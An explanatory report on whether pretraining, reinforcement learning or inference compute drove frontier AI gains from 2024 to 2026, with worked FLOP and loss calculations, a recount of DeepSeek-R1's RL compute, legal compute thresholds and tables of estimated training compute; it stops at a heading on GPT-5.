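# Pretraining scale, reinforcement learning or inference compute: what drove frontier AI gains from 2024 to 2026

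## What are pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Developers improve them by finding better methods and by using more computation. They can use that computation in pretraining, when the model first learns from an enormous body of text; in reinforcement learning, when it practises on tasks that can be scored; and in inference, when it works on a user's request. Up to 2023, nearly all of the growth in computation went into pretraining. In late 2024, the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to having models work longer on each request. Their models then improved quickly, even though OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text barely changed until early 2026. Researchers still disagree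 about which inputs produced the gains.

### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 has about 100,000 distinct tokens and 10^12 parameters, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens of text.

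Pretraining, the first stage of training, starts with a network whose parameters are random. The network reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A formula called the loss measures how much probability the network gave to the actual next token, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the real text slightly more probable. This process, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes formally, repeats over trillions of tokens and produces a base model.

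Anyone can compute a loss by hand. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token and take these illustrative probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

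The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of the last column, 2.76. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, here about 16, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it had to pick among 16 equally likely tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, which would lower the loss on the sentence to 2.53 and the perplexity to a little under 13.

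The same arithmetic with base-2 logarithms gives the number of bits needed to store the text using the model, about 12 for these three tokens. A model that predicts text well therefore also compresses it well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), bases his account of the field on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his view, most other techniques make use of intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

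Developers measure a base model's loss on held-out text, since a model can partly memorise what it trained on. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their loss curves in late 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's curve from early that year.

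### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and chain of thought

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add similar questions, because both kinds of text exist online. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. The simplest part is supervised fine-tuning, which repeats next-token training on a much smaller set of example exchanges so that the model learns the form of a useful reply.

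Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own complete attempts at a task. The developer gives the model a task, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a programming job with a set of tests, and the model generates many attempts, called rollouts. A program checks each one and assigns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful rollouts more probable and failed ones less probable. Engineers call this version reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers also use RL for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and honesty, with people or other models as the judges.

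This training became famous because models that practise on hard problems learn to write out long working before they answer. In this working, called a chain of thought, they try approaches, notice errors and start again. Models that do this are called reasoning models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a well-known American school mathematics contest, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

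The essay also compares how much information a model can get from each kind of training. In pretraining, every token comes with its own right answer, which provides at most 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 bits once the model already predicts well. In RL, a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, and it arrives only at the end of a rollout that may run past 10,000 tokens. Per unit of computation, RL on long tasks therefore provides thousands of times less information than pretraining, and roughly a million times less on the longest tasks. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the essay notes, and the one bit may be very useful because it is always relevant to the task, unlike much internet text. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect RL to produce depth in the subjects that developers choose and less breadth elsewhere.

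RL also needs results that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to RL and describes it as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working over many steps.

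### What a token costs

Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives approximate operation counts for a model with N parameters. Running the model forward over one token takes roughly 2N operations. Training on that token takes roughly 6N, because the backward pass that computes the adjustments takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

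With the round figures above for GPT-4, that comes to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, about a third as much, from the hardware and the length of the run. The gap is unsurprising because the inputs are round numbers and GPT-4 has long been rumoured to run only part of its network for each token, which would reduce the computation.

Companies pay for chips by the hour, so many estimates use GPU-hours instead of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second, about the advertised peak of an Nvidia H100, would perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour and would need 5.8 million hours for GPT-4's pretraining. Real chips run well below their peak, and how far below depends on the kind of work, so the same budget can look different in FLOP and in GPU-hours.

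Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers, and by the 2N rule it grows with every token the model writes. For a network with 10^12 parameters, all of them active, a 500-token reply takes about 10^15 FLOP. A 12,000-token chain of thought takes 24 times as much, and a billion such replies would use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for the whole of GPT-4's training. Reading the prompt, documents and tool output also takes compute. RL uses both inference and training compute, since the model must first generate each rollout and the developer must then train on it.

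### The accepted picture before 2024

Between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, new abilities arrived "through doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales".

Predictable returns gave developers a reason to keep scaling up. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates loss to the size of the model, the data or the compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the model and data grow in proportion. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, and a million times the compute halves it. These gains are small, but the trend was smooth over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate the result of an expensive run from cheap ones. The fitted models had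 at most 1.5 billion parameters, however, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), cited below, is more cautious about such estimates.

Its definition adds a lower bound on the loss and treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can change between regimes.

Methods and data improved along with compute. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those at the reference date counts as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

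*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the split. It uses test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three long-used text collections. To these results it fits a scaling law in which loss falls as parameters and data grow, and each parameter and token counts for more each year. By this estimate, 8.4 months of better methods improved performance as much as doubling compute, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year.

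Physical compute grew even faster, doubling roughly every six months. From 2014 to 2023 it increased about a million-fold, while better methods contributed a factor of about 22,000, for a combined 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, which attributes 58% of the growth to physical compute.

A separate calculation by Ho and colleagues pointed the same way more strongly. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor adds across the possible orders of adding them. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction to compute scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The share for scaling was lowest in the early years and reached about 93% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all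 current language models.) Results like these are why compute is commonly seen as the main source of improvement, with better algorithms contributing less.

That reading has weaknesses, even judged by its own evidence. The 22,000-fold gain is extrapolated from a trend, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Bigger runs and better methods also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some methods help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that all the innovations it tested at small scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9, while at 2023 budgets, switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design, would alone cut it by a factor of 352. The switch accounts for 72% of the measured gains from methods, whereas Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with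 about 20%. The 352 is also an extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, compute and methods were not separate contributions, because much of the transformer's value depended on the amount of compute used.

Ho and colleagues measured the loss of pretrained models and deliberately left out post-training, chain-of-thought prompting and search. These omissions are the study's most important limit for the years after 2023. They mattered less when pretraining took up almost the whole budget.

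### Two yardsticks for capability

Loss cannot measure what RL or longer thinking adds, so comparing models across the whole period requires measuring what they can do. A single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is of little use over several years because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with capability. An S-shaped curve relates these numbers to benchmark scores, and a statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce the real scores. The paper also gives a newer estimate of efficiency gains,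 about sixfold a year. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI advises reading only differences between scores. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, the other capability measure. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 and its successor o3, released four months later, scores 147.1. Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI.

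ECI misses any ability that its benchmarks don't test. A specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field, developers can tune models for the tests, and a single score cannot show that a model has improved at mathematics but not at writing.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled people attempt most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and recorded how long they took. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which file is a shell script, took people seconds. Converting data between formats took 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run fast on graphics chips took eight hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, estimated from a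 fitted curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people five hours, so it can't safely be given all of them. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon isn't the time a model spends working alone. The estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried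 a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes measurement as increasingly difficult. Models' performance on real work lags well behind their test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer than those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work.

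Both measures rely largely on tasks that a program can grade, and METR notes that any such task can also be used for RL training. The measures therefore probably overstate RL's contribution and understate that of pretraining, which improves models across thousands of subjects that nobody tests. For dividing up credit, this bias matters more than the width of the error bars.

### The models that recur

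| Model | Developer | Released | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | End point of the millionfold rise in pretraining |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | OpenAI's general model just before reasoning models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Reference point for ECI, at 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | Preview September 2024, full version December 2024 | First reasoning model |
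| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Successor to 3.5 with an optional long chain of thought |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | Larger pretraining run, not a reasoning model |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Successor to o1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Reference point for ECI, at 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | From the months after OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster |
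| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Latest released model on OpenAI's loss curve |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Anthropic's strongest model on general release |

Developers have not published the size of the training run for several of these models. Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores, but not for o1 and o3, because the compute used for thinking changes the usual relation between training size and results. It thinks both were probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

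### The question

A model's capability depends on how many FLOP go into pretraining, RL and each answer at inference, and on how well methods turn that compute into results. A cleaner mix of training text makes pretraining more effective, better tasks and rewards do the same for RL, and a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens needs less inference compute. The three also interact, since RL builds on the base model that pretraining produced, and a long chain of thought helps a model more if it was trained to use one. The question is how much of the rise in capability from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026 came from more compute in pretraining, RL and inference, and how much came from better methods at each stage.

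## How is reinforcement-learning compute counted?

Pretraining compute can be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training text. RL compute also depends on how many attempts the model makes at each problem, how long they run, how many of them the developer trains on, and how heavily the chips are used in between. Developers rarely publish all of this, and estimates for the best-documented run differ by up to a factor of 100.

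### One training step

In that run, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to help build DeepSeek-R1. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the run's settings.

At each step the system drew 32 problems and the model wrote 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 rollouts. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 in the last fifth of training. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its working inside the required tags.

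DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignore the reward for formatting. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update weights each attempt by its advantage. A clipping rule weakens the incentive to change the model much in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

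If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though generating them used compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and several universities, describes a training recipe that filters out such groups. So even a well-run system generates text that it never trains on.

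DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times. It generated rollouts 8,192 at a time, enough for 16 steps, and trained on each of them once.

### From tokens to FLOP

The 2N and 6N rules from the previous section still apply, but N now means the number of parameters active for each token. (DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token.) Generating a rollout takes 2N FLOP per token and training on it takes 6N, so a rollout used once for training takes about 8N per token, compared with 6N for pretraining text.

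This sum counts two forward passes per token because the model usually runs two, one while writing the token and another during training, which the 6N includes. In the arrangement that Khatri and colleagues use, some GPUs run software built for writing text quickly, while others run the training software, which does its own forward pass over the finished text and updates the parameters. Some published estimates use only 6N for RL, which makes the result a quarter lower. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* includes one such estimate, for a small Microsoft model.

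In an example with invented numbers, a developer pretrains a model with 10^11 active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then runs RL on 50 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10^11 tokens in total. At 8N per token, this takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of pretraining. Model size cancels out, so the percentage is 8/6 times the ratio of rollout tokens to pretraining tokens.

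Changing one assumption at a time moves the percentage a good deal:

| RL run | RL compute (FLOP) | As a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, each trained on once | 4 × 10^23 | 4.4% |
| Same, but rollouts of 30,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Same as the first row, but each rollout trained on four times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 14% |
| 200 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, with 50 million kept for training | 7 × 10^23 | 7.8% |
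| 50 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, with 12.5 million kept for training | 1.75 × 10^23 | 1.9% |

In the last two rows, the developer discards three-quarters of the rollouts. This raises total compute if the developer generates extra rollouts to replace them, and lowers it if the developer trains on fewer. An outsider who knows only how many rollouts the developer trained on will miss the extra generation, and one who knows only how many the model generated may assume training that never took place. For RL to match pretraining compute in this example, each of the 50 million rollouts would have to be 225,000 tokens long.

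The 8N rule gives only a minimum for some methods. GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which requires that copy's probabilities for each token. DeepSeek computed these by running the copy over the rollouts, which added roughly 2N.

### GPU-hours and dollars

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP per second it would perform if its arithmetic units never waited. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a job achieves. A job's GPU-hours equal its total FLOP divided by the product of peak speed, utilisation and 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly rental price of a GPU gives the job's rental cost in dollars.

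Pretraining uses the hardware efficiently because the whole text is available at the start and the chip can work on thousands of positions at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before it, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the parameters and the stored record of earlier tokens from memory. For most models, the arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

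RL adds delays of its own. DeepSeek's system worked in phases (writing, scoring, updating), and after nearly every phase it moved the model out of the GPUs' memory to make room for the next. Rollouts differ in length, so some chips can sit idle until the longest finishes. Khatri and colleagues compared phased training like this with a version in which the generators write continuously and receive new parameters as soon as they are ready. Both approached about the same final success rate, but the continuous version needed fewer GPU-hours because less hardware stood idle. Such improvements count as better methods, although they may not change the number of FLOP.

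Utilisation is lower in RL than in pretraining, but how much lower is not well known. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 5 to 20% and their appendix gives 1 to 10%. If pretraining utilisation in the invented run above is 25%, these RL ranges put RL's GPU-hours at 6% to 111% of pretraining's, while its FLOP stay at 4.4% of pretraining's.

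If a developer rents the same chips at the same price for pretraining and RL, RL's share of GPU spending equals its share of GPU-hours. But RL also has costs beyond GPUs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), published by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that most test environments run on servers without GPUs, and that laboratories recruit people with science doctorates to write problems and marking schemes. A dollar budget may include these server and staff costs, which a FLOP count leaves out.

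### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, three ways

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours. That is about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes. Khatri and colleagues round the GPU-hours to 100,000 and put them at 3.75% of pretraining compute. That is a share of GPU-hours, since pretraining the base model took about 2.66 million H800-hours.

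The best-known estimate in FLOP is far higher. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* appeared before DeepSeek had published its batch size, so it used the one from the company's earlier work, 1,024 problems per step with 64 attempts at each. With 8,000 steps and an average rollout of 4,000 tokens, it estimated that reinforcement learning took about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP it calculated for pretraining. The article identified the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty and suggested the true figure might be half as large, but DeepSeek's batch turned out to be 128 times smaller than assumed.

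DeepSeek's published GPU-hours are enough to rule out the estimate. An H800 doing 8-bit arithmetic peaks at about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so 101,000 hours at full speed would yield 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than the estimate.

The same formula with the disclosed settings gives a much smaller number. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or 5.3 million rollouts. Their average length is still a guess. Epoch AI estimated about 4,000 tokens from a chart, but rollouts grew longer near the end, when DeepSeek raised the limit, so 4,000 to 8,000 is a fair range. At 8N FLOP per token, with N at 37 billion, the run took between 6 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2 to 0.4% of pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism uses an unusual amount of compute during generation, and the reference copy adds another pass. Including both would raise the figure by about half, leaving it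 well under 1%.

| Way of counting R1-Zero's RL | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP, with the batch size borrowed from earlier work | about 20% |
| GPU-hours, as disclosed by DeepSeek | 3.8% |
| FLOP, recalculated from the disclosed settings | 0.2 to 0.4% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from utilisation. Epoch AI calculated that pretraining ran at about 23% of peak, while the RL run, on the recalculated figures, ran at 1 to 2%. The article had described 5% as unrealistically low for RL utilisation.

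Two later Epoch AI articles repeat the 20% figure, although the assumption behind it no longer holds. One of them, on how far reasoning models can scale, uses it as a starting point for thinking about OpenAI's o1. Any argument about other laboratories that assumes R1's RL stage used a fifth of the compute of pretraining starts from a number that is too high, by a factor of five in GPU-hours and at least fifty in FLOP. o1's RL stage could still have been large, because OpenAI may have used many more rollouts, or longer ones, but nobody outside the company knows.

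R1-Zero also accounted for only part of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Generating examples for the fine-tuning stage took another 5,000 GPU-hours and the later training of R1 took 41,000, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000. That is 5.5% of the GPU-hours spent on pretraining.

### What belongs in the total

DeepSeek's $294,000 total excludes the pretraining of the base model. It also excludes the company's earlier tests of its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which used a different type of chip. Both omissions are defensible, but the total therefore covers only part of the cost of developing R1.

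**Experiments and failed runs** are usually the largest item. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest of the spending went on tests at various scales, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed their shares. The companies do not divide this spending between pretraining and RL. If RL, as the newer method, needs more trial and error than pretraining, which seems likely, final runs understate what developers have invested in it. The Epoch AI article on scaling reasoning models raises the same possibility, since laboratories may run many experiments in parallel to learn which problems and rewards work.

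**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train on text written by another model. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. As with rollouts, generation takes 2N FLOP per token, but here N is the number of active parameters in the model that writes the text. If a model with 10^12 active parameters wrote a trillion tokens for the hypothetical developer above, it would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the whole RL run. Whether to count this compute under pretraining, post-training or neither is a matter of convention, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own totals.

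The problem is worse for reasoning models, because a developer can skip much of the RL by fine-tuning on chains of thought from another developer's reasoning model. Nvidia did this with output from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft did it with output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both companies' RL stages look like they used very little compute, partly because another developer had already done the earlier RL.

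**Grader models.** R1-Zero needed no grader model because programs checked its answers. To reward helpfulness and harmlessness in the later training of R1, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one on 66,000 pairs of answers and one on 106,000 labelled prompts. Training them took little compute compared with pretraining, but running them uses compute throughout reinforcement learning. A grader the same size as the model adds about 2N for every token it reads, and more if it writes out its reasoning before giving a mark. According to Patel and AJ, laboratories now use language models to judge work that no program can check, so the compute used for grading has probably grown.

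An environment is the software a model acts in and gets results from, such as a code runner, a web browser or a simulated computer. An environment running on a server without GPUs adds almost nothing to the FLOP count, but it can still slow the run and leave GPUs idle, which raises the count of GPU-hours. Checking answers was slow enough in DeepSeek's system that its engineers overlapped it with the other phases to keep the GPUs from waiting.

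**The base model.** Several releases can start from one pretrained model. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the group's database of AI models, a model's training compute includes the pretraining of any base model it reuses, and fine-tuning has its own column. This works for a single model, but adding up a company's models this way counts the same pretraining more than once. Three releases built on the invented base model, each with its own RL run, would be listed at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 2.8 × 10^25 in total, although the developer had used only about 1.0 × 10^25. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting a shared base once. Anyone tracking RL's share over several releases has to choose one of these conventions, and the choice matters most when a developer keeps the same base model and scales up RL.

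### What the law counts

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so they had to settle some of these questions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's law firm summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. RL therefore counts in full, and so does the pretraining of a reused base. A developer that pretrained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 4% of that for RL would exceed the threshold.

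That list does not include synthetic data. One could argue that generating text with a second model does not modify the first, though training on that text does. Epoch AI notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, also added up pretraining and post-training compute and left out synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations.

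The European Union sets a lower threshold and counts more compute. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest the classification. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers must count all computation that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. RL rollouts fit that description, because the update is computed from them. It is less clear whether rollouts that the developer discards count, and experiments on other models seem not to.

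The guidelines also cover distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. For the basic test of whether a model is general-purpose, a distilled model's compute includes the original model's, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

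All these thresholds are measured in operations, the unit in which RL tends to look smallest. They also treat an operation used for RL as equal to one used for pretraining. Among other objections, Epoch AI disputes this equal treatment because it believes RL has lately produced more capability per FLOP.

The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines offers two ways to estimate total compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. The two should roughly agree for pretraining but may not for RL. A provider that took R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and applied the 23% utilisation of DeepSeek's pretraining would report about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting tokens gives a tenth of that or less.

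## How much compute went into each stage of frontier models?

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, and the few that disclose anything tend to give a ratio between stages or an upper limit. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek said that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

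Outsiders estimate the rest. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, including the surprising one in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The most detailed guesses about Anthropic's newest models come from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, in a reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | RL | Total (FLOP) | Disclosed or estimated |
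|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Nearly all | Very small | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI from hardware and duration |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Nearly all | Very small | 3.8 × 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI from benchmark scores |
| o1 (2024) | Probably GPT-4o's | 1 to 30% of pretraining | Above 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 3 × 10^24 | 5.5% of pretraining GPU-hours, under 1% of FLOP | About 3 × 10^24 | GPU-hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
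| Grok 3 (2025) | Not separated | Not separated | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Nearly all | Very small | 6.4 × 10^25, or above 10^26 | Two estimates, both from Epoch AI's data |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Not separated | Not separated | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative estimate by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published | About equal to pretraining | Not published | RL share disclosed by xAI |
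| GPT-5 (2025) | Not published | Not published | Probably below GPT-4.5 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Not published | All post-training above 10% of pretraining cost | Not published | Share disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | About 7 × 10^25 | At most 3 × 10^25 | Probably below 10^26 | Ceiling disclosed by Anthropic for most 2026 models, the rest from Nesov's guesses |
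| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Not published | Not published | Nesov's guess |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Not published | Not published | Not published | None |

Until reasoning models arrived, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI.

### How outsiders arrive at a total

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, Epoch AI calculates the training compute from them, as it did for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP). For GPT-4, it estimated compute from the chips used and the length of the run. Often it has neither kind of information, so it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its estimate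 is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the true figure for one model at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst case was DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. A curve fitted to ordinary models will overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer, and Epoch AI only partly corrects for this by leaving out models less efficient than the Llama 3 family.

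Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method. The usual figure, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is based on benchmark scores. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, and it estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. That is 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours, or 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run, the chips would have to average about 21% of peak to match the benchmark-based figure. That is possible, but the hardware evidence suggests a larger run.

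### The case that GPT-5 was smaller

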